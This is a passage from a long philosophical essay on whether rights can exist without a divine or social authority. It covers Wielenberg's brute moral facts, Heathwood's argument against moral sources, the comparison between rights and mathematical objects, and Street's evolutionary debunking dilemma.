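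Cuneo, in a review of *Robust Ethics* with the same title, worries that the model, divine causation, explains something obscure by something more obscure. Suikkanen (2016), in *Wielenberg, Erik. Robust Ethics*, objects that we have no idea how divine causation is supposed to work, so the comparison does not tell us how pain makes an act wrong. Divine causation is also an odd model for an atheist, who thinks it never happens. At most, the comparison shows that theists already accept a relation of this general kind.

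Wielenberg could say that the hermit's capacities ground his right rather than cause it, as picketing grounds a strike. But anyone who knows what a strike is can see why picketing amounts to one, and Mackie would say that nobody can see in the same way why pain amounts to wrongness. William Lane Craig made a similar complaint in a debate with Wielenberg, calling the link unintelligible and asking how an abstract object like badness comes to be attached to a physical situation (Reasonable Faith's *Highlights from Debate with Erik Wielenberg. Part One*).

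Cuneo sets out Wielenberg's reply to critics of brute making. Suppose a critic says that a theory's reliance on a brute making relation between distinct properties is a reason to reject it. The critic then seems to think that one property of the theory, its reliance on brute making, gives it a different property, that there is reason to reject it. If nothing explains this connection, the critic has accepted the kind of relation he objects to. This is a good reply to critics who believe in irreducible facts about reasons. Others can say that "there is reason to reject it" means only that the theory is less likely to be true, and then try to explain why unexplained connections make a theory less likely.

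More broadly, Suikkanen fears that Wielenberg's theory resembles extreme scepticism, which is nearly impossible to refute but which most philosophers ignore because it does not help them understand anything. This criticism seems too harsh on the principle about rights, which connects many particular rights with a few facts about people. It is fairer to the claim that these rights are non-natural. An expressivist could endorse the same principle about hurting people, so Wielenberg has to say what we understand better by regarding it as a fact about a special kind of property.

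### Whether the principle helps to ground the right

Philosophers also disagree about whether the principle is part of what gives the hermit his right. If it is, a beating wrongs him partly because of a non-natural fact. Melis Erdur and Max Hayward object to this. In their view, genocide is wrong because of the pain and death it causes, and nobody should stop caring about these on learning that there are no non-natural properties. Some non-naturalists reply that the principle only states that the pain is enough to make the act wrong. Van Doorn argues that this reply undermines their own position, because if natural facts were enough by themselves, there would be no reason to regard moral facts as non-natural.

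Berker, in *The Explanatory Ambitions of Moral Principles*, denies that moral principles ever help explain particular moral facts. If a principle only specifies which acts are wrong in every possible circumstance, it explains nothing, because showing that something must be so does not explain why it is so. If it instead identifies what makes acts wrong, the features it mentions already explain their wrongness without it.

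David Enoch's comparison with drinking laws suggests a reply to Erdur. A girl may not drink because of her age, and the law explains why her age matters, so the two explanations don't compete. Likewise, a non-naturalist can say that the visitor wrongs the hermit because the beating hurts, and that the principle explains only why hurting people matters morally. Erdur would still find it strange that explaining this requires anything beyond the pain. Her objection seems strongest against someone who would care less about the hermit's pain if he gave up non-naturalism, but there is no obvious reason why a non-naturalist would care less.

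### Craig, Wainwright and Adams on foundations

Craig argues that without God, humans are only "accidental by-products of nature" and so have no rights. Wielenberg objects to the word "only", because atheists typically agree that humans evolved and will die, but also think that humans reason, suffer and fall in love, and these may be the features that matter. If Craig thinks that nobody could reason unless God existed, his argument is about minds rather than morality.

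In a debate with Craig, the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong said that rape is wrong because it harms the victim. Craig asked why an atheist should think that harming people has any moral dimension. He was assuming that morality needs a foundation outside morality. Wielenberg replies that Craig's own theory lacks one. Craig derives our duties from the commands of a loving God, whom he identifies with the Good, so he relies on the unexplained principle that people are obligated to do what the Good commands. This is close to Ralph Cudworth's old objection that a lawgiver cannot create the duty to obey him. Craig had complained that secular philosophers help themselves to moral principles as though from a shopping list. Wielenberg thinks that both sides do this and differ only over which principles they take.

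William Wainwright, an American philosopher of religion, offers a more general argument. He suggests that trivial necessary truths need no explanation but that non-trivial ones do. Wielenberg answers that many theists already believe in a non-trivial necessary truth with no explanation, namely that God exists. Wainwright responds that the cases differ because nothing could have caused God, whereas something could have caused moral facts, since it is at least not obviously incoherent to suppose that God's commands cause them. Wielenberg replies that it is also not obviously incoherent to imagine a stone floating in space with nothing else in existence, not even God. If the lack of obvious incoherence were enough to make something possible, God would not exist necessarily. The second difference, according to Wainwright, is that God's nature explains his existence, although we do not know that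 nature well enough to see how. But one can then ask why God's nature has this remarkable feature.

These replies work against theists who accept an unexplained God, but not against someone who holds that every fact has an explanation, or against an atheist who is suspicious of all brute necessities.

The American philosopher Robert Adams developed the best-known theory of this kind in *Finite and Infinite Goods* (1999). He holds that the Good is God in the way that water is H2O, which is a claim about what goodness is, not about what the word means. Other things are good because they resemble God. On this view, if the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius was merciful, his mercy was good because it made him resemble a God who is merciful in every possible circumstance. Adams can thus explain a link between mercy and goodness that Wielenberg would have to treat as a brute fact.

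Wielenberg objects that if God is the Good, as Adams holds, Adams cannot use God to explain why the Good exists. "There is water because there is H2O" similarly explains nothing, because water is H2O. So on Adams's theory too, it is a brute fact that the Good exists and that it is merciful and just. This does not cancel Adams's advantage, because a theory that leaves a few facts unexplained may still explain many others.

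Adams relies on God's commands to get from goodness to duties. According to Cuneo, Wielenberg argues in *Robust Ethics* that this fails for reasonable people who do not believe in God. Adams holds that a command creates an obligation only for someone who recognises that it comes from a legitimate authority. A visitor who has become an atheist after thinking carefully about religion recognises no such command, so it seems God's command would not oblige him to leave the hermit alone.

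Cuneo, who is attracted to both theism and non-naturalism, complains that Wielenberg spends most of his effort on Craig's extreme claim that nothing would matter without God. Thinkers like Adams and Wolterstorff claim only that God helps to explain certain things. One of these may be why moral reasons outweigh self-interest. A theist can say that acting immorally puts a person at odds with a being of immeasurable value, so the reasons against it are decisive. Cuneo thinks that being able to explain this would count in a theory's favour, and doubts that Wielenberg's theory can. But the theist's explanation needs the premise that greater values give people weightier reasons, which looks like another unexplained principle. It also makes the visitor's relation to God decisive, rather than the hermit's broken arm.

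### God and the standard metre

People once defined the metre as the length of a particular metal bar. It made no sense to ask whether the bar was a metre long, because "a metre long" just meant "as long as the bar". The American philosopher William Alston compared God to this bar, and Craig adopted the comparison. If likeness to God's character is the standard of goodness, it makes no sense to ask whether God is good, and his commands are not arbitrary, since they express that character.

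Büttner and Dolby (2025), in *A Critique of the Neo-Platonist Theory of Moral Value*, argue that the comparison fails. The people who chose the bar could point to it before anyone knew what a metre was. Theists who define goodness as likeness to God need a similar way to pick out God, so they cannot define God as a morally perfect being without circularity. Büttner and Dolby think Craig falls into this circle when, after using the comparison, he justifies choosing God on the ground that only a morally perfect being is worthy of worship.

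Theists can avoid the circle by describing God's character in other terms, for example as loving and compassionate, as the Bible portrays it. But then the description alone defines goodness. Suppose someone defined a bachelor as a person of the same sex and marital status as Dorian Gray in Oscar Wilde's novel. Once we learned from the novel that Gray is an unmarried man, we could define a bachelor without mentioning him, so it would not matter that he never existed. Likewise, if a good person is one who is loving and compassionate, there can be good people whether or not God exists. The metre was different because no description could replace the bar that defined it.

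This is convincing about definitions, but Adams was not trying to define a word. He could say that, whatever "good" means, love is good because a loving being actually exists. Büttner and Dolby think he misapplies the comparison with water, but that alone does not refute his claim about what goodness is. The comparison with the metre does little to support him, because those who chose the bar could have chosen a longer one and measured everything just as well. No theist would want to say that a crueller god would have done just as well as a standard of goodness.

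Büttner and Dolby also argue that a chain of justification has to end in a claim rather than an object, which bears directly on Craig's demand for a foundation. In practice, theists end it with claims such as "it is good to be loving and kind", and atheists can end it there too. Unlike Wielenberg, Büttner and Dolby do not believe in brute moral facts, because they regard moral judgements as commendations rather than statements of fact.

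### Heathwood's argument

Wielenberg argues from particular theories, mainly those of Craig and Adams. Heathwood gives a general argument that morality could not have a source at all. It can be set out in steps:

1. Take any theory that names a source for moral truths. Its central principle has the form "Whenever a certain non-moral condition holds, a certain moral condition holds in virtue of that."
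2. A principle of this form is itself a moral claim. So if the theory is correct, the principle is one of the moral truths that need a source.
3. If the source makes the principle true, it does so only because of a further principle, to the effect that whatever the source endorses is true. That is also a moral claim, so it needs a source as well, and this goes on for ever.
4. If the principle instead makes itself true, the explanation is circular.
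5. Otherwise, nothing makes the principle true.
6. So no such theory provides a source for all moral truths.

The argument applies in the same way to a divine command theory, to the contract theory of the philosopher Ronald Milo, and to a realist principle like Ross's:

| | Divine command | Contract | Ross's realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why beating the hermit is wrong | God forbids it | Rational people choosing rules for their society would forbid it | It injures him |
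| The principle behind this | Acts are wrong because God forbids them | Acts are wrong because such people would forbid them | There is a moral reason against an act because it injures someone |
| What it would take for the source to make the principle true | A further principle that God's declarations about morality are true because he makes them | A further principle that whatever such people would agree on about morality is true because they would agree on it | Ross names no source |
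| What is left without a source | The divine command principle, or the series of principles behind it | The contract principle, or the series of principles behind it | The principle about injury |

Someone might accept the endless series in step 3, arguing that if each principle in it has an explanation, nothing is left to explain. Heathwood replies that the series as a whole is a moral truth with no ground. Even if he is wrong, every explanation in the series includes a moral principle, so the series never reaches a source outside morality.

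The second step is the easiest to resist. A contract theorist may say that her principle is a theory about morality, not a moral claim. Heathwood answers that it has the same form as the principle that people ought to keep their promises because they made them. If principles of this form are not moral claims, then Ross, like the contract theorist, can explain every moral truth, so she has no advantage over him either way.

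Heathwood leaves open whether divine command and contract theories are true. He compares morality to law. Legislators made jaywalking illegal in Los Angeles, but they did not make it true that illegality there depends on what legislators do. Likewise, morality could depend on God or on human agreement, except for the basic principle that it depends on them. Darby's view that all rights depend on social recognition fits this pattern. It would be odd if his view were itself true only because some society recognised it. If nothing makes it true, he cannot object to natural rights merely for resting on a principle nobody made, though he may have other objections.

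### The escape by identity

A naturalist may think she can avoid brute principles by saying that a moral property just *is* some non-moral property. The American philosopher David Lewis proposed that being a value just is being something we would, under ideal conditions, be disposed to desire to desire. On this view, if we would desire to desire honesty under those conditions, that fact about us is the same fact as honesty's being a value, so we need no law connecting the two to explain why they always go together.

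Heathwood replies that Lewis's identity is itself a claim about value. Together with ordinary facts about our desires, it implies that honesty is a value. Someone who believes that nothing has value could not accept it. Similarly, the claim that pain is the firing of certain nerve fibres is a claim about the mind, although it mentions nerves. So we can ask what makes Lewis's claim true, if it is true.

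Heathwood looks for an explanation of the moral identity by comparing it with the geometric truth that being a triangle is the same thing as being a three-sided polygon. The meaning of the word "triangle" doesn't make this true, since triangles would have had three sides even if nobody had ever spoken. Saying that this is simply the nature of triangles only repeats the claim. One could say instead that being a triangle is composed of the properties of being three-sided and being a polygon, but that is also a truth of geometry. Heathwood concludes that the identity may well be brute, and that if a moral identity can be explained by the properties that compose it, that explanation will also be a moral truth.

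Other philosophers think natures explain more than he allows. In *The Source of Normativity*, Bengson, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau (2023) complain that very few realists have tried to explain the fundamental facts about what people ought to do, and propose an explanation that appeals to essences. On this kind of account, it might be part of the essence of wrongness that cruelty for fun is wrong. If this counts as an explanation, basic principles are not brute. But the explanation involves no authority, and the facts about the essence of wrongness are still moral facts.

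Rights would be less mysterious if they were identical with some natural property, and Heathwood does not deny this advantage of the appeal to identity. But it is hard to think of a natural property such that having it just *is* being owed something by the visitor, and Lewis's proposal, which concerns value, does not provide one.

### Whether fewer brute facts are better

Even if every moral theory has at least one brute principle, some may have fewer than others. Heathwood says that theories like divine command and contract differ from Ross's theory at most in how many brute principles they have. They do not differ even in this way from a realist form of utilitarianism, whose only basic principle is that people ought to maximise happiness.

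A difference in degree can still matter. Physicists preferred Newton's single law of gravitation to separate rules for falling apples and orbiting moons because it explained both. A divine command theorist could claim the same advantage if one principle about God covered promises, injuries and debts of gratitude, which Ross has to list separately. But physicists prefer the simpler theory when it fits the evidence at least as well. Utilitarianism has only one basic principle, yet it implies that the visitor who beats the hermit owes him nothing in particular. Someone who is sure that the visitor does owe the hermit something should not give up that belief just to have fewer principles.

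Counting a theory's brute facts is also hard. Ross could join all his principles into one long sentence with "and", but that would not make his theory simpler. The divine command theorist has only one principle, but she also needs a God with a particular character who issues particular commands. For people who already believe in such a God, this adds nothing to what they already accept, but for an atheist it is a much larger addition than another principle about injury.

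Craig has said that some ultimate standard is unavoidable and that God is the least arbitrary place to stop. Wielenberg says that God's existence seems to him to need an explanation more than the badness of pain does. Many people will share his reaction, but the fact that something seems to need no explanation is weak evidence that it has none. Most people never wonder why the night sky is dark, for example, but astronomers have found an explanation.

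A theory with a single principle would have a clear advantage over Wielenberg's list if it also explained why the visitor owes it to the *hermit* not to beat him. Divine command theory does not obviously explain this, since a man who disobeys God seems primarily to wrong God. Contract theory looks more promising, because people who make an agreement owe it to each other to keep it. But the hermit and the visitor have never made one, so a contract theorist would have to explain how an agreement they *would* have made can make one of them owe something to the other.

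## Whether rights could exist as numbers do

According to Wielenberg, the principle behind people's rights would be true in any possible universe, although nothing makes it true. This is easier to believe if other truths are like this, and arithmetic is the usual example. Nobody had to decree that two and two make four, and a government that declared the answer to be five would be mistaken. Clarke and Price compared moral truths to those of geometry, and Ross compared his principles to axioms. But philosophers also disagree about what makes arithmetic true, and even about whether numbers exist, so the comparison makes the case for rights no stronger than the case for numbers.

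### Platonism and its rivals

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Platonism in the Philosophy of Mathematics* (2009) defines mathematical platonism as the view that there are mathematical objects, that they are abstract, and that they do not depend on intelligent agents or their language, thought and practices. An abstract object is not in space or time, so it cannot cause anything. The modern view is named after Plato but leaves out his account of how people come to know such objects.

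The best-known argument for the first claim goes back to the German logician Gottlob Frege. "Evelyn is prim" can be true only if Evelyn exists. "Eleven is prime" seems to have the same structure, so it can apparently be true only if eleven exists. Since eleven is prime, eleven must exist.

This assumes that mathematics is true. The American philosophers W. V. Quine and Hilary Putnam defended that assumption by pointing out that science cannot do without mathematics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indispensability Arguments in the Philosophy of Mathematics* sets out their argument roughly like this:

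1. We ought to believe in all and only the things that are indispensable to our best scientific theories.
2. Mathematical objects are indispensable to those theories.
3. So we ought to believe in mathematical objects.

Physicists believe in electrons because theories about electrons explain their experiments. Those theories also refer to numbers, and Quine thought it was a double standard to accept the electrons but not the numbers. A fact about prime numbers also seems to help explain a fact about insects. Some North American cicadas emerge every 13 or 17 years, perhaps because 13 and 17 are prime. A predator with a four-year cycle would meet every generation of a twelve-year cicada, but a thirteen-year cicada only once in 52 years.

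Nominalists deny that abstract objects exist. One of them, the American philosopher Hartry Field, rejects step 2. He rewrote a large part of Newton's theory of gravitation without referring to numbers, and argued that mathematics is useful because it shortens calculations, not because it is true. As a fictionalist, Field considers "eleven is prime" literally false but true in the story of mathematics, much as "Oliver Twist lived in London" is true in Dickens's novel. Nobody has yet rewritten all of modern physics in Field's way. Penelope Maddy, another American philosopher, rejects step 1. She points out that scientists often analyse water waves as if the water were infinitely deep, though none of them believes it is.

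Other nominalists accept that there are prime numbers between 10 and 20, but say this can be true even if there are no such objects as numbers. All these positions have counterparts for rights. If Field is correct and rights are like numbers, the hermit's right is a useful fiction, which is close to what Mackie thought.

### Two and two without God

Bruce Russell, an American philosopher, uses arithmetic in *Ethics and Theism* to argue that morality does not depend on God. He tests whether one thing depends on another by supposing the other away. For example, a building depends on a particular cement block if it would fall down without that block. His argument about arithmetic is this:

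1. If mathematical truths depend on God's existence, they would not be true if God did not exist.
2. But two and two would still make four if God did not exist.
3. So mathematical truths do not depend on God's existence.

He then gives the same argument for morality, replacing step 2 with the claim that enslaving people would still be wrong if God did not exist. He allows exceptions where something outweighs or cancels the usual objection, such as when a tyrant will torture the same people to death unless someone enslaves them.

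The new step 2 does not beg the question merely because a believer in divine commands will reject it, since the opponents of any valid argument have to reject one of its premises. But there must be a reason to accept the premise that does not already assume the conclusion. Russell thinks the premise is obvious to anyone who understands it. He also recalls the general in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov* who has his hounds tear a child apart in front of its mother. Nobody needs to find out whether God exists before concluding that the general did wrong.

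That is surely true, but it concerns how people know about wrongness, not what wrongness depends on. People can see that a glass contains water without knowing about hydrogen, yet there would be no water without hydrogen. Robert Adams thinks wrongness is related to God's commands in a similar way. He could therefore say that our intuitions about a world without God are no more reliable than a medieval farmer's intuitions about a world without hydrogen.

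Russell answers that people can test moral theories by imagining cases. Suppose a healthy man is choking in a hospital cafeteria, and the only other person there could secretly let him die so that his organs save five patients. Most people think this would be wrong, and they count it as evidence against the theory that the right act is always the one with the best consequences. No imagined case could be evidence that water is not H2O. This difference is a good reason to think moral inquiry is unlike chemistry. Adams might reply that imagined cases only help people describe the role wrongness plays in their lives, and leave open what plays that role.

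Another difficulty is that many theists think it is impossible for God not to exist. On the standard logic of "would" statements, anything would be true if something impossible were the case. It would then be true both that slavery would be wrong if there were no God and that it would not be wrong, so Russell's conclusion would no longer follow. He needs a stricter reading of "would", which ordinary speech seems to have. For example, if there were a largest prime number, many textbooks would be mistaken, but it sounds false to say that cows would fly.

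Russell's test also has exceptions. Suppose a building rests on one block, and a second block would take the weight if the first crumbled. The building would stand without the first block, even though it now rests on it. Similarly, slavery might be wrong because of God even if it would have been wrong without him. An atheist can accept this, since she needs only the claim that slavery is wrong if there is no God.

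Even if the argument succeeds, it does not establish platonism. Field could agree that arithmetic would be the same without God, because he thinks there are no numbers either way. The argument also does not yet concern rights, since it concludes that enslaving people is wrong, not that anyone owes it to them to leave them free. Russell could replace "would be wrong" with "would wrong them", but Bentham would find that version less obvious.

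### Justice where there are no people

William Lane Craig and J. P. Moreland, another American Christian philosopher, find it hard to understand the idea of moral values without a god or people. In a passage Wielenberg quotes, they say it is clear what it means for a person to be just, but "bewildering" to be told that justice itself exists when there are no people.

Wielenberg replies that saying justice "just exists" means only that certain states of affairs obtain, such as that it is just to give people what they deserve. He says this obtains whether or not there are any people, just as various states of affairs about dinosaurs still obtain although the dinosaurs are gone. The comparison is imperfect because dinosaurs once existed. A better one might be the fact that a giant twice a man's height, with the same proportions, would weigh about eight times as much, although no such giant has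 ever lived.

In *Do moral facts not require an explanation?*, the philosopher Glenn Peoples objects that Wielenberg has changed the subject, because Craig and Moreland were puzzled by the thing called justice and Wielenberg has offered them only truths about justice. But if those truths are enough to make a person just when she gives others their due, it is unclear what the thing called justice would add.

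Craig's alternative, which identifies the Good with God or God's nature, has a similar problem. Crozat (2025), in *A View on the Possibility of an Ethics Without God*, points out that if goodness is a property and properties are abstract objects, then God would be an abstract object and so could not be a person or cause anything. Craig also holds that values are properties of persons and cannot exist apart from them. Even if he is right, this requires only that persons exist, and Büttner and Dolby argue that people could be good without a god.

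Craig and Moreland's doubt is partly justified in the case of rights. Consider this principle:

Necessarily, for any x and y, if x can suffer and make plans, and y can choose whether to attack x, then x has a claim against y that y not attack x without good cause.

This could be true in a universe with nobody in it. The word "necessarily" is essential, because without it the principle would rule out only actual exceptions. An empty universe contains no exceptions to any claim about people, so it would be equally true there that it is permissible to harm everyone who can suffer. With "necessarily", the principle also covers what would be the case if there were people.

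An actual claim, by contrast, needs particular people. The hermit's claim against the visitor requires a hermit to hold it and a visitor whom it binds. On Hohfeld's definition, if the hermit were the only being who had ever lived, he would have no claims, because nobody would owe him anything. His right is therefore less like the number seven than like the fact that there are seven apples in his kitchen. That fact depends on the apples, whereas seven would be prime without them. So the comparison with numbers can apply only to the general principle or the relation of owing, not to the rights of particular people.

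### Where rights and numbers differ

| | Arithmetic | Principles about rights |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Two and two could not have made five | Defenders say that beating people for fun could not have failed to wrong them |
| Effects | Numbers cause nothing | The principles cause nothing, although people's beliefs about them do |
| Agreement | Nearly complete about sums | Wide about unprovoked beatings, poor about property and animals |
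| Proof | Mathematicians prove theorems from axioms | Philosophers can derive particular rights from principles |
| Use in science | Physicists use mathematics constantly | No science seems to need them |
| Authority over action | A sum gives nobody a duty | A claim puts somebody under a duty |

If platonists are right about numbers, some truths are necessary and concern things that have no effects, so principles about rights can't be rejected for having these features. Teh and Loke (2025), in *The Moral Argument for the Existence of God*, regard comparing rights to numbers as a kind of category mistake, because mathematics has nothing to do with relationships between persons. But there are also necessary truths about relations between ordinary things. In one of Russell's examples, if place A is downstream from B, and B is downstream from C, then A is downstream from C. Nobody had to decree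 this, and it would be true even if there were no rivers.

The difference in agreement matters less than it seems to. Moore imagined a man who adds 5, 7 and 9 and gets 34 because he thinks 5 and 7 make 25. His disagreement with everyone else does not cast doubt on the correct answer, and Moore thought that mistakes in ethics were similar but harder to find. Russell adds that a logic textbook of 1875 wrongly taught that a die face that had not come up for a long time was almost certain to come up next. But a student can check a sum in a minute, and nobody has found a comparable check for disputes about property.

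In his book *Morality and Mathematics* (2020), Justin Clarke-Doane, a philosopher at Columbia University, argued against another common assumption, that mathematics has proofs while morality has only opinions. His *Précis of Morality and Mathematics* (Clarke-Doane 2024) concludes that our mathematical beliefs have no better claim to be provable or self-evident than our moral beliefs. Every proof starts from axioms, and some axioms are far from obvious. For example, the axiom of choice says that, given any collection of non-empty sets, one can pick a member from each, even if the collection is infinite and there is no rule for choosing. This harmless-sounding axiom implies that one could divide a solid ball into a few pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Mathematicians therefore prove what follows from their axioms, and philosophers can likewise work out what follows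 from Ross's principles.

Numbers and rights differ more importantly in their usefulness to science, which is the main support for platonism. The American philosopher Gilbert Harman pointed out in 1977 that physicists appeal to mathematical principles when they explain their observations, but never seem to need moral ones. If so, no version of Quine and Putnam's argument supports rights. This does not show that rights don't exist, since mathematicians also study infinite sets that physicists have no use for, though Quine dismissed the higher parts of set theory as "mathematical recreation". But a philosopher who believes in numbers only because of physics has no similar reason to believe in rights, and would need other grounds for trusting her moral judgements.

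The last difference, authority over action, matters most. Peoples argues that impersonal things such as numbers cannot require anything of us. On this view, doing wrong, unlike getting a sum wrong, lets somebody down, and Peoples suggests that this somebody is our creator. In our case, however, the natural candidate is the hermit, who can make the demand without the principle about attacks having to make it. But no truth of arithmetic puts people under duties regardless of what they want, and this authority is one of the things Mackie found strange about moral facts.

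### Rival geometries and rival rights

Clarke-Doane is himself a pluralist about mathematics. Euclid's parallel postulate implies that a line has exactly one parallel through any point not on it. Other geometries allow many parallels or none. Physicists can ask which geometry fits the space we live in, but pure mathematicians do not have to choose, because each geometry is true of its own structure. Clarke-Doane thinks that, similarly, some set-like things obey the axiom of choice and others do not, so people who disagree about the axiom can both be describing something real.

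He makes an exception for arithmetic. Without definite facts about arithmetic, he argues, there would be no definite fact about whether a theory contradicts itself, and a physical theory that contradicted itself would predict everything. If rights resemble arithmetic, there may be one true system of rights, but if they resemble geometry, there could be many. But his reason for treating arithmetic as special does not apply to rights.

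Recall the medieval lord who thinks that noble birth gives him a right to the labour of peasants. The pluralist can say that peasants do not *owe* him their labour but do "twin-owe" it, where twin-owing is a relation that follows the lord's principle. Applied to this case, Clarke-Doane's argument runs as follows:

1. If properties and relations are as plentiful as platonists usually suppose, there is twin-owing as well as owing.
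2. A peasant could know all the facts about both.
3. He would still have to decide whether to work in the lord's fields, and he cannot both go and stay at home.
4. So knowing what he owes does not settle what he is to do.

A mathematician can study both Euclid's geometry and a rival geometry without having to choose between them, but the peasant has to choose what to do. Clarke-Doane concludes that practical questions are objective in a way that most mathematical questions are not, because they require a single answer, but that facts do not determine that answer.

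Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, answers several objections. One is that owing may be a more natural relation than twin-owing, just as being gold is a more natural property than being either gold or cheese. He replies with an example from the philosopher Matti Eklund. In it, two communities call different foods "tasty", and the foods that one community likes all happen to contain a certain chemical element. That community's word picks out a more natural property, but its members do not have better taste. Another objection is that the relation of twin-owing does not exist. Clarke-Doane answers that the peasant could still ask whether to be guided by what he owes or only by facts about hunger and whips.

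The American philosopher Sarah McGrath offers a counterexample to the idea that facts never settle such questions. Knowing that it will rain, she argues, surely settles whether to expect rain. Clarke-Doane denies this in *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath* (2024), partly by arguing that someone can accept the premises of a valid argument, doubt the rules of logic and still wonder whether to draw the conclusion. This reply weakens his case. If knowing that it will rain leaves open whether to expect rain, then the gap he has found also exists outside morality, and nobody stops believing in facts about the weather because of it.

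Clarke-Doane also grants that the peasant *ought* to be guided by what he owes. But he objects that the lord can say, just as truly, that the peasant "twin-ought" to be guided by what he twin-owes. A defender of rights will answer that what someone twin-ought to do has no bearing on what to do. Clarke-Doane would ask which fact makes that so, and would expect the lord to cite a twin of that fact. He thinks people can escape this objection only by treating "What ought I to do?" as a question to answer with a decision, as Margaret Macdonald did when she compared assertions of rights to decisions.

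Eklund has doubts about the argument. In *The Normative Pluriverse* he criticises how Clarke-Doane presents the challenge and offers what he considers a better version. He also thinks pluralism about moral properties has serious problems, which Clarke-Doane does not discuss much.

Whatever its merits, the argument gives no advantage to people who think that rights need an authority. If God forbids the lord to take the peasant's labour, there is presumably also a relation of twin-forbidding, under which God twin-permits taking it. Even without such invented relations, a peasant who knows what the king commands still has to decide whether to obey.

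### Truths about rights without special objects

Some philosophers accept that there are truths about rights but deny that these truths require special objects. This view, often called relaxed realism, is associated with Ronald Dworkin, Derek Parfit and T. M. Scanlon. Parfit compared truths about reasons with the truth that 7 × 8 = 56. Scanlon divides thought into domains, such as science, mathematics and morality. The standards of each domain determine which of its statements are true, provided that these do not conflict with statements in another domain. On this view, moral reasoning settles whether the hermit has a right, and there is no further question about what in the universe corresponds to that right.

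Jack, Khuramy and Schulz illustrated the idea in 2024 by comparing reality to a canvas. Someone who accepts that the Sun exists has to paint a Sun on it, but doesn't have to add anything to accept that torture is wrong. In 2025 Miles Tucker argued that relaxed realists don't even have to believe in moral properties. They can accept that the hermit has a right without believing in an abstract thing called a right, just as a nominalist can accept that there are prime numbers between 10 and 20 without believing in numbers.

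Teh and Loke ask who decides what to paint, and suspect that the answer makes morality subjective. But the painter in the comparison only records what she has to believe in, and she doesn't create the Sun by painting it. Their better objection is that a truth with nothing grounding it is much like a brute fact. Relaxed realists avoid Mackie's strange objects, but they leave the basic principles about rights as unexplained as Wielenberg does.

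Teh and Loke mainly object that something without "ontological weight" cannot lay a claim on anyone, so moral truths must rest on an authority, and ultimately on God. But the visitor faces the hermit, who is as solid as he is and can complain, rather than a weightless abstraction. Teh and Loke could still ask why the visitor owes the hermit anything. If they answer that God commands it, they need the principle that people ought to obey God, and a relaxed realist can ask what gives that principle its weight.

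Teh and Loke also cite Paiman Karimi, who defends relaxed realism but conceded in 2024 that an undemanding account of moral belief makes the view hard to distinguish from quasi-realism. Quasi-realists like Simon Blackburn also say that the hermit really has a right. Karimi tries to restore the difference with a theory of what moral beliefs do in the mind. Without some such difference, "there are truths about rights" might express only a firm commitment.

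Clarke-Doane's objection seems the most serious. If a domain only has to be coherent and not conflict with science or anything else, the lord's talk of what peasants twin-owe him may pass the test just as our talk of what people owe one another does. Scanlon could say that peasants do not owe the lord their labour. That is true by the standards of our domain, but the lord does not deny it, since he is talking about twin-owing. To show that the peasant has a reason to stay at home, Scanlon has to add that owing, unlike twin-owing, bears on what to do. He has to defend this further claim about reasons by moral argument, because coherence alone does not favour either side.

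## How anyone could know of rights that no authority declared

People can find out which legal rights they have by reading the law. If the hermit has a right that no god, legislature or community declared, there is no text to consult. If the principle behind it is also a non-natural fact that causes nothing, as Wielenberg thinks, no one can detect it by its effects. Yet people who believe in such rights think they are often correct about them, so they need to explain how.

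### A match that needs explaining

In 1973 the American philosopher Paul Benacerraf raised this difficulty about numbers. He assumed that a person can know something only if she has a suitable causal connection with the facts that make it true. Someone knows that a cup is on the table, for example, because light from the cup reaches her eyes. If numbers exist outside space and time, nobody has such a connection with them, so it seems nobody could know that two and two make four.

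Hartry Field restated the problem in 1989 without relying on any theory of knowledge. If platonists are right, mathematicians' beliefs closely match the facts about numbers, and Field thought this match needs an explanation. Suppose someone claims to have true beliefs about daily events in a remote village in Nepal, although nothing connects her with the village. If we became convinced that nothing could explain how she got them right, we would stop believing her claim. Beliefs about rights face a similar problem if they match facts that neither cause them nor result from them.

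People can know a fact that did not cause their belief in it, because something else may explain both the fact and the belief. Astronomers know about next year's eclipses, which have not caused anything yet, by observing the motions of the Earth and Moon that will cause them. A believer in natural rights could likewise look for something that explains both the rights and people's beliefs about them.

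Saying that the principles behind rights are necessary, and so could not have been false, does little to explain how anyone could know them. A man who believes a theorem because a coin came up heads is lucky to be right, even though the theorem could not have been false. Pluralists about mathematics like Clarke-Doane have an easier answer, because if every consistent theory is true of some structure, mathematicians can hardly go wrong as long as they are consistent. Applied to rights, however, the same answer would vindicate the medieval lord.

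### Street's dilemma

*A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street 2006) makes the problem harder by explaining moral beliefs without mentioning moral truths. Street argues against the view that some truths about value hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes. She thinks that people's ancestors inherited unreflective tendencies to feel that a situation calls for a certain response, rather than complete judgements, such as that they ought to help those who help them. In her account, these tendencies shape the judgements that people later put into words.

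As evidence, Street points out that people in very different cultures think they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and think deliberate harm is a reason to shun or punish whoever did it. Creatures who believed the opposite would have left few descendants. Chimpanzees also seem inclined to help those who have groomed them or shared food with them. Street suggests that if we had evolved more like lions, mothers might not hold it against a male if he killed their young.

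Her argument can be set out like this:

1. Natural selection has greatly influenced what people value.
2. Realists must say either that this influence has some relation to the independent truths about value or that it has none.
3. If it has none, most of our value judgements are probably false, and any true ones are true by luck.
4. If it has some relation, then selection must have favoured ancestors who grasped those truths.
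5. That is a scientific hypothesis, and a worse one than its rival.
6. So realists must accept either a far-fetched scepticism or bad science.

Street compares step 3 to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. The rival hypothesis in step 5 is that value judgements helped our ancestors by getting them to behave in useful ways. Parents who felt that they should care for their children did so, and more of their children survived, whether or not the feeling was correct. True beliefs about predators helped our ancestors avoid being eaten, but non-natural truths posed no physical threat. The realist's hypothesis also does not explain well why people tend to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group, a tendency many people now think is a mistake.

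Realists can object to step 3 that people have spent thousands of years correcting their values by reflection. Street answers that reflection only tests some value judgements against others, so if all of them are distorted, reflection will be distorted too. This seems too pessimistic about general reasoning skills such as noticing inconsistencies, since selection would have favoured fairly reliable ones. But she is right that these skills cannot supply moral premises. For example, a man who notices that he cares about his neighbours but not about similar people abroad can become consistent by caring about everyone or about no one.

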